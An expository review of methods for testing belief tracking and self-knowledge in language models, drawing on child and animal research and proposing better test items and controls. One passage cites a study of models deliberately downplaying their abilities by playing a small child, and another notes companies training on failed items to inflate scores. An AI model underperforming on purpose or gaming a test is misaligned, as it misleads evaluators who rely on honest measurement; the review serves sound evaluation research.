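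Hu and colleagues prefer to ask what computation a model uses, and they describe several ways a test can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model might predict that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. A company might train its model on the items it failed, which raises the score without changing how the model reaches its answers. Each alteration to a test also adds demands, such as reasoning about materials or keeping track of more characters, and a model may fail because of those demands.

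Turning a scene into text creates another problem. A child watching a puppet show sees everything at once and picks out what matters, but a reader assumes that the writer mentioned each detail for a reason. Hu and colleagues imagine a transparent-bag story which adds that Sam "cannot smell" and "cannot taste" what is in the bag. Both statements are true and irrelevant, but they suggest that Sam has to rely on the label. In one published item, a label "confusingly" describes a hard drive's contents, so a reader expects somebody to be confused. Post-training rewards models for picking up such hints, which may make them worse at these items.

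### Forty-one models and the word "thinks"

A much more controlled set of stories comes from Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. In one of them, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home, and the passage breaks off at "David thinks the wine is in the". There are 12 stories, each in 16 versions that vary four things:

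- whether the character is there when the object moves
- whether the last sentence says what the character thinks or where the character looks
- which place the story mentions first
- which place it mentions last

Every story mentions both places twice. That makes 192 passages, and half of them are true-belief twins.

Trott and colleagues did not ask the models for an answer. They read off the probability of each place as the next word and calculated

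log odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.3 and "fridge" 0.1, the log odds are log 3, or about 1.1. A positive number is correct when David was away during the move, and a negative number is correct when he saw it. A model that always prefers the garage therefore scores 50%.

Of 41 models with public weights, 14 reliably shifted their log odds according to what the character had seen, always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best model reached 74.5%. People who completed the same passages scored 82.7%, which is a better benchmark for the models than 100%. Larger models generally did better, but the main sample consisted of fairly small models, mostly far behind the frontier even when the study came out. The results therefore show what text prediction can produce at that scale, not what the best systems can do.

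The most useful finding for anyone writing a test is that both models and people favoured the original place more when the last sentence used "thinks" than when it used "looks for", possibly because we tend to say someone "thinks" something when we doubt it and "knows" it when we don't. This effect remained when Trott and colleagues allowed for whether the character had seen the move. They report a single effect for the true-belief and false-belief passages together, which implies that "thinks" pushes towards the right answer when the belief is false and the wrong answer when it is true.

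The verb effect in people fell almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. The effect of what the character had seen was larger in people than in any of the models. So the statistics of language may be enough to explain how people react to "thinks", but none of the 41 models learned from those statistics to be as sensitive as people are to what a character has seen.

### Newer models and altered stories

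Models that write a reasoning trace do much better on standard stories, but they also have a new weakness. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reproduces another group's results on reworded Maxi-style stories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of those models, all now old.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
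|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| QwQ 32B preview | 27.5 | 90 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| o1-preview | 100 | 36 | 68 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64 |

The true-belief score of o1-preview shows that it often attributed a false belief to characters who had none, much like the children in Fabricius's study. Someone who ran only the false-belief stories would miss this and conclude that the model had mastered the task. A program that always attributed a false belief would score 100, 0 and 50.

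De Haan and colleagues also wrote 14 new stories based on Ullman's alterations and tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on them. The models passed most of the stories. Claude got full marks on ten with reasoning, but only half the points overall without it. Every model had trouble with the same two alterations. When the containers were transparent, GPT-5 got half marks and the others got none. When the object lay *on* something rather than *in* it, so that anyone entering the room would see it, every model scored zero.

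In one of the failed stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. Claude seems to have matched the story to a familiar pattern, but De Haan and colleagues suggest instead that the model cannot picture the room. The item may also be at fault, because "where will he look" could refer to the moment before Adu walks in, when he still believes the flower is on the chest. Human scores on the same items would help decide between these explanations.

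Models also struggle in other tests to work out what others can see. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 questions covering 46 kinds of task. Accuracy was mostly between 90 and 100% on the kinds of task used in earlier benchmarks, so those can no longer tell good models apart. In the category covering what another person perceives, median accuracy was only about 20%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the models were probably making a consistent mistake, such as describing the scene from the wrong side, or else some answers in the key are wrong.

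In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) replaced stories with a game that has no familiar pattern for a model to match. Two copies of a model each get a profession and see the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word without communicating. For example, one might be a baker and the other a florist, with the words "oven", "bouquet", "wedding" and "time".

- If each knows the other's profession, they should settle on "wedding", which suits both.
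- If only the baker knows the other's profession, the florist has no reason to choose anything but "bouquet", and the baker should see this and choose it too.
- If neither knows, both should ignore their own professions and choose "time", the common word that has nothing to do with either.

Both players always know who knows what. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. In the third it did poorly unless it was prompted to think about what the other player knew. Most of the 13 other models scored about 20 to 30% in the second condition. In the third they almost always failed without that prompt, usually because at least one player chose the word that suited its own profession. Rocca and colleagues conclude that these models confuse what they know with what their partner knows.

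Gemini's near-perfect scores call for some caution because Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, which may match its associations better than those of other models. This possible advantage makes its failures in the third condition more convincing.

### Acting on someone else's belief

A model can describe a person's belief correctly and then fail to use it when predicting what that person will do. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives the example of Mary, who picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy and walks to the till. Models correctly answer that she does not know about the mould, but when asked what she will do next, they often predict that she will report it.

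Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, made models use beliefs to plan. The model gets a goal such as "Liam believes Ava is in the break room, but she is in the lobby". It can move people and objects between rooms, but it cannot talk to anyone. To reach this goal, it could bring both people into the break room, send Liam out and then move Ava to the lobby. Slater and colleagues also made a matching question-and-answer version of every goal to compare the two item by item. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

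| Model | Passed by acting | Passed by answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10% |

The four better models do about equally well when they answer questions, but GPT-5 is far ahead when they have to act. It also did better than the 40 human participants, though they used a visual click-and-drag version and each did only 15 tasks. GPT-5's success in one format hardly predicted its success in the other. When acting, it succeeded on 82% of the tasks it had answered correctly and 73% of those it had not. Nobody has explained why, but the results would match more closely if both formats relied on a single ability.

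The planning task also has the behaviour-reading problem. The simulator works out each character's belief by tracking what that character has observed, so a model that plans by the rule "people believe what they last saw" can do everything the task requires. Slater and colleagues accept that models may be using shortcuts.

Games against an opponent have a different weakness. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk, while a program that adapted to their play acted as the employer and chose whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, and it did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned at different depths.

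Sohail and colleagues also had some models predict the employer's next move before choosing. This raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's earnings from 14.2 to 22.4 points per round, although its predictions were right less than half the time. A model can therefore score higher without having a better idea of what its opponent will do. Experimenters who use actions to test for a belief should check that success depends on that belief.

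### Looking for the belief inside the model

Researchers can also study the model's computation directly, as Hu and colleagues recommend. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used simple stories. In one, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". Every story names two colours, so the model can't succeed by copying the only colour mentioned. The order of the painters varies at random, so repeating the last colour fails half the time.

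Steele and colleagues looked for where the model stores its answer by copying a small part of the activations from a story whose answer was red into a story whose answer was blue. If the answer changed to red, that part held the colour. The same part held the colour whether the question was about what someone believed or what was true, so it does not indicate whether the colour is believed or real. Another part of the activations, at the position of the question, does indicate this. When they swapped that part, the model gave the real colour instead of the believed one, or the reverse, without bringing over a colour from the other story.

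These models evidently distinguish beliefs from facts and use the distinction when they answer. They also infer beliefs from what a character could see. When the researchers changed whom the character had seen, the inferred belief changed in 99% of cases, while beliefs stated in the story hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than a test score, and it came from models with as few as 7 billion parameters. But the stories make explicit who saw whom, so a model could produce the same answers by following the rule "give the colour used by the painter she saw". Finding the mechanism therefore shows how the model applies its rule, but does not establish whether the rule is about minds.

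### Writing new items

Anyone who writes a new false-belief item should write several versions together. In one example, Tomas leaves the van keys in the desk drawer and goes to lunch. While he is out, Ines moves them to the filing cabinet. The model has to say where Tomas will look first, and the correct answer is the drawer. The table shows what to add to this version.

| Control | What changes | Right answer | What it catches |
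|---|---|---|---|
| True-belief twin | Tomas watches Ines move the keys, then goes to lunch | The cabinet | Always naming the first place, or assuming that anyone who leaves is mistaken |
| Altered access | Ines sends Tomas a photo of the keys in the cabinet, and he looks at it | The cabinet | Matching the familiar shape of the story |
| Changed wording | The story mentions the places in another order, and the question uses "thinks" | The drawer | Repeating the last place, or reacting to the verb |
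| Factual question | "Where are the keys now?" | The cabinet | Losing track of the scene |
| Action | The model may send Tomas one message, at a small cost, to save him a wasted search | Send it only if he is mistaken | Describing a belief without using it |

The matching true-belief item should also get the changed wording, because "thinks" biases the model towards the original place and may cause errors only in that item. For altered access, a photo is a better choice than a glass drawer, because the model is told that Tomas has seen the keys and doesn't have to infer it from the glass. If an item does depend on glass, a separate question about whether Tomas can see the keys will show where the reasoning fails.

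The factual question is worth asking even if it seems too easy. *CoMMET* (2026) tested models on stories in which a child looks for an object in the wrong one of two places. The models often could not say where the object really was, and some named a third place. If a model gets the location wrong, a wrong answer about the child's belief would be little evidence that it fails to track beliefs.

An experimenter can also vary what the model knows while keeping a character's belief the same. One experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adapts a task that Susan Birch and Paul Bloom devised for adults. The character always believes that the object is in the blue container. The model learns either which container now holds the object or only that the object is no longer in the blue one. It then estimates the probability that she will look first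 in each of the four containers, with the total adding up to 100%. If its estimate for blue is lower when it knows the object's exact location, its own knowledge is influencing its account of what she believes.

The experimenter should follow Kosinski in counting an item as passed only if the model gets every version right. The experimenter should also report each version separately, because an average can hide a pattern like o1-preview's. Human participants should answer the same items, including the altered ones. If many participants also say that Adu will look on the chest, the item needs rewriting before anyone uses it to judge a model.

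## Testing whether a model applies belief tracking to itself

In the sweet-box task, which Gopnik and Astington used in 1988, a child finds pencils in a sweet box. The experimenter then asks what another person would expect to find there and what the child expected at first. Three-year-olds tend to answer "pencils" to both questions.

*Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (Perner, Leekam and Wimmer, 1987) tested three simpler explanations for such errors. Children might have forgotten the facts, not known what people normally expect, or misunderstood the question. Younger three-year-olds still had trouble when they remembered the facts and the experimenters had tried to remove the other two problems. The researchers concluded that children of this age cannot yet treat the same statement as both false and believed.

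### Own beliefs and other people's

If we perceive our own beliefs directly, children should learn to answer questions about their own beliefs correctly before questions about other people's. Gopnik (1993) argued in *How we know our minds* that they don't, and that the adult feeling of direct access is an illusion. The early evidence conflicted. Children in the 1987 study did better on their own past beliefs, while those in Gopnik and Astington's study did better on other people's. In *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) compared 117 sets of results about children's own beliefs with 118 about other people's and found no reliable difference.

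Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, found that young three-year-olds do slightly better on their own past beliefs than on other people's, while older four-year-olds do slightly better on other people's. The pattern appeared in two analyses of published work and in records of 1,231 children from Sobel's laboratory. Sobel also simulated experiments by drawing samples from those records. Even with 200 children in each age group, more than half of the simulated experiments failed to detect the pattern.

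Sobel suggests that young children have some early access to what they know. Once they understand that a surprise has changed their belief, the question about themselves tests their memory of the old belief, and what they now know interferes with recalling it. The early advantage is hard to reconcile with Gopnik's account, but it is too small to show that self-knowledge works differently from knowledge of others.

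Even a recording may not help. Zelazo and Boseovski (2001), in *Video Reminders in a Representational Change Task*, showed children, mostly three-year-olds, a video of themselves giving the wrong answer. The children could report what they had said on the video, but most still claimed to have known the real contents all along. (Another group had found in 1999 that a similar video did help.)

A chat model always has such a recording, because its earlier answer is in its context window. If it said "sweets" and later reports that it had expected sweets, it may only be repeating that answer. The sweet-box task is therefore a poor test of a model's self-knowledge, and testing whether the model recognises what it does not know now is more useful.

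Children recognise some kinds of their own ignorance much more easily than others. Michael Rohwer and colleagues reported in 2012 that even three-year-olds admit they don't know what is in a box when they have seen nothing go in. But until they are over five, children who have seen two objects and know that one of them went in tend to claim they know which one. Seeing part of what happened apparently makes them feel they know the rest.

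### A game of asking, telling and passing

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) put language models in a similar position. The model is player A. Its teammate is B, and its opponents are C and, in most scenarios, D. The players start in a room with an empty bag, box and basket. The model reads a short account in which players put objects into the containers, move them, and leave or enter the room.

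Anyone in the room sees everything that happens there, but nobody can see inside a closed container. A player outside learns only who enters or leaves. The rules state that the account will not describe objects moved while the player is outside.

At the end, the experimenter announces which player will have to name the contents of a particular container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, the model can do one of three things:

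- ask any player what is in one container, for half a point
- tell any player what is in one container, also for half a point
- pass, which is free

Players may lie, and the first team to reach four points wins. Ackerman used four conditions.

| Condition | When the model should pass | When it should act |
|---|---|---|
| Self Knowledge: the model will answer | It saw the last object go in and has stayed in the room | It has left and others are still inside, so it should ask B |
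| Teammate Knowledge: B will answer | B saw the last object go in and has stayed | Someone has swapped the object while B was out, so the model should tell B |
| True vs False Belief: B will answer from outside | The object B saw is still there, or is back | Someone has swapped the object, so the model should tell B |
| Teammate vs Opponent: anyone may answer | An opponent will answer, or only an opponent could tell the model what it needs to know | B needs something the model knows, or the reverse |

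In the last condition, lying to an opponent who will answer also counts as correct. The items are balanced so that a model scores 50% if it always chooses the same one of the two plausible actions.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, some of them both with and without a reasoning trace. Each model played each of the 26 scenarios ten times, with different objects and containers. Ten people, recruited from online groups interested in AI alignment, played each scenario once. A search of about 4.6 trillion tokens of public training text found few or no copies of most of the game's distinctive phrases, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the game.

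### Results with and without a trace

A model that must reply with only its action has to decide in one forward pass, because its first token settles the choice. Under this restriction, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance overall. Some newer models matched people at tracking what others knew, but none was clearly above chance in the Self Knowledge condition. People did about equally well in all four conditions.

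The claim about tracking others needs some qualification. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.3% on Teammate Knowledge but only 60% on True vs False Belief, because models often told B something that B already believed. GPT-5.2-chat scored 98.3% on both. In the Self Knowledge condition, both models scored exactly 50%, which is the score a model gets if it passes every time. So did three of the other five models in the group Ackerman studied more closely.

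With a reasoning trace, the best models were nearly perfect in every condition, and several matched people on Self Knowledge. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box and the model leaves the room. GPT-5 chose to pass when it had to answer immediately. With a trace, it wrote that the others could have moved the apple, then asked B.

Ackerman also found that scores on Self Knowledge without a trace did not correlate with scores in any other condition, and takes this as a sign of a specific deficit. But if many of the better models score exactly 50%, the scores vary little, which would make any correlation hard to detect.

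### When asking pays

A model might detect that it could be wrong and still score higher on average by passing. Let p be the probability that it would answer correctly without help. Passing scores p points on average. Asking a teammate who knows the answer and tells the truth scores 1 point minus a 0.5-point deduction, or 0.5 points, so asking is better only if p is below one half. The table shows the results for different values of p, and what they would be if Ackerman had deducted fewer points for asking.

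| Chance that the apple is still there | Passing earns | Asking earns, at a cost of 0.5 | Asking earns, at a cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The instructions don't specify how often objects move while a player is away. A model that assigns a 60% chance to the apple still being in the box should pass, but Ackerman scores passing as an error. The best action is clear in the two conditions about B's beliefs, because the model can see whether B is right. Telling B earns half a point instead of nothing if B is wrong, and passing earns a full point instead of half if B is right. The scoring is therefore least reliable in the condition meant to reveal a missing self-model.

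One published trace shows a model reasoning in this way. DeepSeek R1 saw B put a brick in the bag, and then R1 left the room. It wrote several times that it could not be sure the brick was still there. It calculated that asking would earn half a point and passing would earn a full point if nothing had changed, decided that the brick had probably stayed, and passed. In another scenario R1 correctly asked, but its argument was worse because it compared asking only with guessing wrongly and did not consider that it might guess correctly.

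The human results don't remove the problem. People evidently thought that asking was worthwhile, but each of them played all 26 scenarios and could have learned that someone often moves an object while a player is away. The models couldn't have learned this, because they received each scenario in a separate conversation. People may also have guessed that an experimenter who offers a chance to ask expects players to use it.

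### Taking the payoffs away

Ackerman ran two control experiments that help distinguish ignorance from a sensible gamble. In one, a list of what each player knew or believed replaced the story, while the actions and payoffs stayed the same. In the other, the models read the usual stories but answered a one-word question instead of choosing an action. The table shows average accuracy without a reasoning trace for models that had done reasonably well in at least some conditions. The first two rows cover seven models and the last covers six.

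| What the models did | Own knowledge | B's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an action after reading the story | 53.2% | 89.3% |
| Chose an action after reading the list | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Answered "Do you know for certain...?" or "Does B know for certain...?" | 61.5% | 95.0% |

The one-word question is the better control because it involves no gamble. A model that passes only because the apple has probably stayed put should still say that it doesn't know for certain. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-chat were right 52.5% of the time on this question, so the payoffs cannot fully explain their failure. The payoffs may explain more of Gemini 3 Flash's results, since it answered 77.5% of the questions about its own knowledge correctly but scored only 50% when it had to choose an action.

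The seven weakest models still available to Ackerman scored 73.8% on the question about themselves, higher than the capable models. Recognising one's own ignorance may not be an ability that these models gained as they improved, and better models may simply be more inclined to say that they know.

The results with the list of beliefs are harder to interpret. Six of the seven models scored 100% on Self Knowledge with the list, which shows that they could follow the rules and would give something up to get information. But besides stating what the model believed, the list said what was in the container when the model left and added that "Things can happen while you are out of the room." A model could take that as a hint that something had happened.

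Ackerman's comparison between self and other has another confound. When B has a false belief, the story describes the swap that B missed. When the model is out of date, the story cannot describe what it missed, because the model was not there to see it. The models may therefore have trouble with events the story leaves out, regardless of who missed them. Readers normally expect a story to mention whatever matters, and in some traces R1 relies on this expectation even after quoting the rule against it.

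To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could have B and the model watch the same object go into the bag and then leave the room together, with C and D still inside. Neither B nor the model can now be certain what is in the bag, because C or D could have changed the contents. If the model answers that it knows what is in the bag but B doesn't, it is failing to apply belief tracking to itself. If it answers that both know, it is failing to consider events it has not read about.

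Opus 4.6 showed a hint of the first pattern in another scenario. B had seen an orange go into the bag and then left, and nobody moved it. Without a reasoning trace, Opus told B about the orange anyway. It may have treated anyone who leaves the room as having outdated information, and failed to apply this to itself. Or it may just have a habit of sharing information, which Ackerman thinks is common among models that cannot write out their reasoning.

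### Extra events and extra changes of belief

A model could also fail because the stories are long and confusing. To check for this, Ackerman wrote scenarios with more events but no more changes in what the players knew or believed. Models without a reasoning trace did about as well on these as on the originals.

In another comparison, Ackerman kept the number of events the same but increased the number of changes in knowledge and belief. For example, B leaves, someone swaps the object, making B's belief false, and someone then puts the original back, making the belief true again. The models made more errors on these items. Ackerman takes this as evidence that the models track what other players know and that, somewhat like people, they have a limited capacity to do so.

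The result makes it less likely that the models merely reacted to the length of the story. But a change in belief usually involves moving the object that the question is about, while an extra event can involve something irrelevant. Following an object through several moves is harder even without keeping track of beliefs. Asking the models what is really in the container, in the same scenarios, would show how many errors come from losing track of the object.

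The load experiments reveal little about self-knowledge in models without a trace, because those models already score at chance and have almost no room to get worse. Models with a trace did worse on the conditions about others when there were more belief changes, but not on Self Knowledge. Ackerman sees this as suggestive evidence that these models solve Self Knowledge without continuously tracking what they know.

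The models could be using a simple rule of asking whenever the story ends with "you" outside and the question is for "you". An experimenter could check by having all the others leave just after the model does. The model would hear them go and could infer that nobody was left to move anything, so it should pass, whereas a model following the simple rule would ask.

### "You" as a character in the story

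Even a model that passes all these controls might be treating "you" as one more character. Models can keep a character's knowledge apart from their own. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (2024) tests a model on the sweet-box task while it plays a small child whose parent presents the box. If the model answers "pencils", it could be imitating a three-year-old well, so we couldn't infer from that answer what the model can do.

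The room in Ackerman's game is also invented, but the model's ignorance is partly real. Its context window contains no information about what happened to the apple after "you" left, so the model lacks the answer it will have to give. If it works this out and asks B, it has used information about its own knowledge to guide its action. That is a self-model by the definition used here, even if the model inferred its own ignorance the same way it would infer any character's.

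The wording of the reasoning traces gives weak evidence that point of view matters. Models that called themselves "you" tended to do worse on Self Knowledge, and those that wrote "I" tended to do better, although very heavy use of "I" was associated with traces in which a model kept insisting that it knew the answer. Ackerman argues that the traces must therefore do more than trigger memorised responses. But the correlation could also arise because stronger models happen to write "I" more often. An easy test would be to start the same model's trace in either the first or second person and compare its choices.

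Experimenters could also run the test without a story. A model might save a figure in a shared file, work on something else, and then have to report the figure, with the option of reopening the file for a small penalty. In some trials, but not others, another program would be able to change the file in the meantime. Experimenters would state in the instructions how often changes occur, so that they could work out when reopening the file is worth the penalty. Here "you" would refer to the system that did the work, and failing to check would be a practical fault as well as a reason for a low score.

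A pass on that test would still not show privileged access. In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich (2004) distinguish detecting a mental state (finding out what someone currently thinks or wants) from reasoning about it (using that information to make predictions). They propose a separate mechanism for detecting our own states, but accept that we may use the same machinery to reason about ourselves and others. In both the game and the file test, anyone with a copy of the text could work out what the model has missed. To test for something like detection, an experimenter has to ask about a fact that isn't in the text, such as whether the model can answer a particular question correctly.

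## Measuring confidence without asking for it

An opt-out test lets a subject decline questions, so the subject does better if it knows which ones it can answer. Knowing this would be a form of self-knowledge. Psychologists have given such tests to a dolphin, monkeys, rats and infants. Since the 1990s, they have disagreed about whether an animal that declines the questions it can't answer knows anything about itself.

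### The animal and infant experiments

The first subject was Natua, a bottlenosed dolphin. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) reviews the experiment, which Smith's group published in 1995. Natua heard one tone per trial and touched either a "high" or a "low" response. Half the tones were exactly 2,100 Hz and counted as high, and the rest were between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz and counted as low. A third response let Natua skip the tone and go on to an easy one.

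Natua could tell the tones apart until they came within about 20 Hz of the high one, and he skipped most often at about 2,085 Hz. People given the same task behaved almost identically. On difficult trials Natua also swam slowly, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Observers who didn't know the pitch rated these behaviours, and their ratings rose and fell with how often he skipped.

In 2001 Robert Hampton tested memory in rhesus monkeys. Crystal (2019) says in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* that other researchers came to see his design as the gold standard. A monkey saw a picture on a touch screen, waited, and then chose between two icons before the test appeared. One icon led to the test, which showed the same picture among three others. The monkey got a peanut for touching the original picture and nothing for a mistake. The other icon led to a guaranteed reward that the monkey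 liked less than a peanut. On some trials the monkey had to take the test.

The monkeys declined tests more often after long delays. They were also more accurate on tests they had chosen than on forced ones, especially when the delay was long. *Play It Again* (Foote, 2010) adds that Hampton sometimes left out the first picture, so the monkeys had nothing to remember. From the first session, they declined these tests more often than normal ones.

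Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted this design for rats in 2007. A rat heard a noise lasting two to eight seconds, then poked its nose into one hole to take a test or another to decline it. The test was to press one lever if the noise was short and another if it was long. The rat got six pellets for a correct answer, none for a wrong one and three for declining. Three rats declined most often when the noise was close to the boundary between short and long, at about four seconds. They also did worse on those noises when they were forced to take the test than when they chose to.

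Five other rats took the test almost every time, and Foote and Crystal concluded that these rats had not learned what the holes did. Putanumonit's blog post *Metacognition in the rat (n.)* (2022) gives an explanation more favorable to the rats. A rat that guesses between two levers is right half the time and earns three pellets on average, the same as it gets for declining, so it should take the test if it has any idea of the answer. The five rats may have been better than the others at choosing when to take the test, much like the models that passed in Ackerman's game of hidden objects.

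Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don’t know*, gave a similar choice to 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, sometimes behind a curtain so that the infant couldn't see which. After 3 to 12 seconds the infant pointed to a box. Half the infants had learned beforehand that they could turn to their parent for help instead.

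The infants who could ask for help pointed to the right box 66% of the time, against 56% for the others. The difference was just as large without the curtain trials (69% against 57%). Infants asked more often when they hadn't seen the toy hidden or had to remember its place for longer. But 14 of the 40 never asked, and their accuracy was also 56%. Some may have felt sure of themselves, and others may not have understood that they could ask.

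### Comparing forced and chosen answers

The forced tests show how well the animal does when it can't avoid the difficult problems. Suppose it gets 63 of 90 forced tests right, or 70%. It can then decline any of another 90 tests of the same difficulty, and it declines 30.

- If it declines at random, it gives up about 21 right answers and 9 wrong ones. It gets 42 of the remaining 60 right, which is still 70%.
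- If it declines the 30 on which it would only have been guessing between two levers, it gives up 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones. It gets 48 of the remaining 60 right, or 80%.

If an animal scores 80% on tests it chooses to take and 70% on tests it is forced to take, its decisions to decline are connected to what it knows. *Dolphins on the Witness Stand* (Goldsmith and Koriat, 2003) reports that people are also more accurate when they may withhold answers, and that they withhold more when the reward for accuracy is higher.

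This arithmetic also raises a doubt about the infant result. Goupil and colleagues found that infants who could ask for help made fewer mistakes but pointed to the right box on about the same share of all trials, which they take as evidence that these infants were not simply more motivated. But with two boxes, an infant who asks for help only when it would otherwise guess should lose about as many right answers as wrong ones, so right answers should have fallen too. Perhaps being able to ask also made infants try harder, or perhaps their mistakes were not guesses, as when an infant keeps pointing to the box that held the toy last time. With 78 infants in the analysis, a real fall in right answers may also have been too small to detect.

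### Being unsure and knowing it

A rat could score 80% and 70% without any knowledge of its own uncertainty. Suppose 30 of the 90 noises are close to the boundary, and the rat gets half of those right and 80% of the rest. If it has learned that noises near the boundary earn pellets less often, it can decline them as it would avoid food that had made it ill.

A researcher can look for this by comparing chosen and forced tests of the same noise. A difference could suggest that the rat is reacting to more than the noise, but it could also arise because the same noise doesn't seem equally long every time. Smith and three colleagues proposed this explanation in 2008, using a simple model in which the variation is enough to produce a difference without metacognition.

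In their model, each response has a strength, and the strongest response wins. "Short" is strongest for the shortest noise and weakens as the noise seems longer, while "long" does the reverse. Declining has the same modest strength for every noise, because it always brings some food. In the following made-up example, the noises are numbered from 1 (shortest) to 8 (longest). The strength of "short" halves with each step up from noise 1, the strength of "long" halves with each step down from noise 8, and declining has a strength of 0.2. The rat hears noise 4, for which "short" is correct, 200 times.

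| What noise 4 seems like | Strength of "short" | Strength of "long" | Response with a choice | Response when forced | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | Short | Short | 15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.03 | Short | Short | 45 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.06 | Decline | Short | 80 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.13 | Decline | Long | 45 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.25 | Long | Long | 15 |

If the rat must take every test, it gets 140 out of 200 right, or 70%. If it can decline, it takes only 75 tests and gets 60 right, or 80%. The model reproduces the standard result for a single noise without representing uncertainty.

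Peter Carruthers made a similar argument in 2008, in terms of beliefs and desires. A weak belief gives an animal little reason to act on it. If Natua weakly believes that the tone is high and almost as weakly that it is low, neither response attracts him much, and he prefers to move on to an easy tone. The weakness of his beliefs affects what he does, but he needn't have any belief about that weakness. Even an uneasy feeling might only make him want to get away, without amounting to the thought "I don't know." By the definition used here, an animal like this has no self-model, because it has no information about how poor its information is.

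Other researchers count some of this behaviour as a basic kind of metacognition. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* separates "procedural" metacognition from the "metarepresentational" kind. An animal with the procedural kind might follow a rule, such as looking for more information when something is hard to remember, without being able to represent the rule. A demonstration of either kind is supposed to show that the animal uses private, internal cues. If the dispute is about what to call metacognition, another experiment won't settle it, so a better question for experiments is which cues the animal uses.

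### Making the simpler explanation harder

Smith and colleagues reply that the dolphin Natua could not have learned to avoid a particular tone. A tone of 2,085 Hz is only about an eighth of a semitone below 2,100 Hz, and he heard the tones about a minute apart with other sounds in between. They doubt that any animal could hear such a tone as a separate type. This is a good answer to the claim that Natua learned a response to middling tones, but Carruthers's explanation requires only two weak, conflicting beliefs. Smith and colleagues also cite Natua's hesitation, but a dolphin torn between two responses might hesitate whether or not it knew it was unsure.

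They also object to the mathematical models. Someone could fit the same curves to a person who openly reports doubt, so a good fit doesn't show that metacognition is absent. Crystal accepts that the models may be wrong about how animals think. In his view, the models show only that the standard results don't require metacognition, and evidence for metacognition must be a result that these models can't produce.

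Experimenters have tried several ways to get such a result:

- **The choice comes before the test.** Hampton's monkeys chose before they saw the test pictures, so they could not react to anything in the test itself. Crystal points out that a fading memory can stand in for the noise in the response-strength model. Its "remember" response weakens with delay until declining wins, and a trial without a picture leaves no memory at all.
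- **The experimenter withholds feedback.** In experiments published in 2006, monkeys got their rewards late and in scrambled order, so they could not connect a reward with a particular answer. Crystal thinks a small, constant tendency to decline could explain these results too.
- **The task changes.** Monkeys have also declined appropriately as soon as they met a new task. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2025), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, cite several such tests. A habit of avoiding middling noises would not help with a memory test, but a general tendency to decline when no response is strong would.

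These designs rule out most explanations based on particular stimuli, but they don't rule out Carruthers's explanation, because a weak memory or belief is just as weak before the test, without feedback and in a new task. Hampton (2019) nevertheless concludes that some monkey behavior seems to depend on introspecting private mental states.

In Foote's experiment, rats heard a noise and then either had to take the test, had to hear the noise again, or could choose between the two. If a rat knows when it is having a bad moment, it will ask for a repeat mostly at those times, and it may still do badly afterwards. Forced repeats also happen at good moments, so rats should do better after a forced repeat of a difficult noise than after one they chose, and they did. Foote's simulation of the response-strength model supports her conclusion that the model can't explain this. The result may not rule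 out every first-order explanation, though, since a distracted rat might both avoid the test and hear the repeat badly.

The infants' results are harder to explain by learning from rewards. Each infant had at most two trials at each level of difficulty, and they didn't ask for help more often as the session went on. Some infants in the other group also looked at their parents, but no more often on difficult trials, which is evidence against the idea that infants turn to a parent by default when no answer comes to mind.

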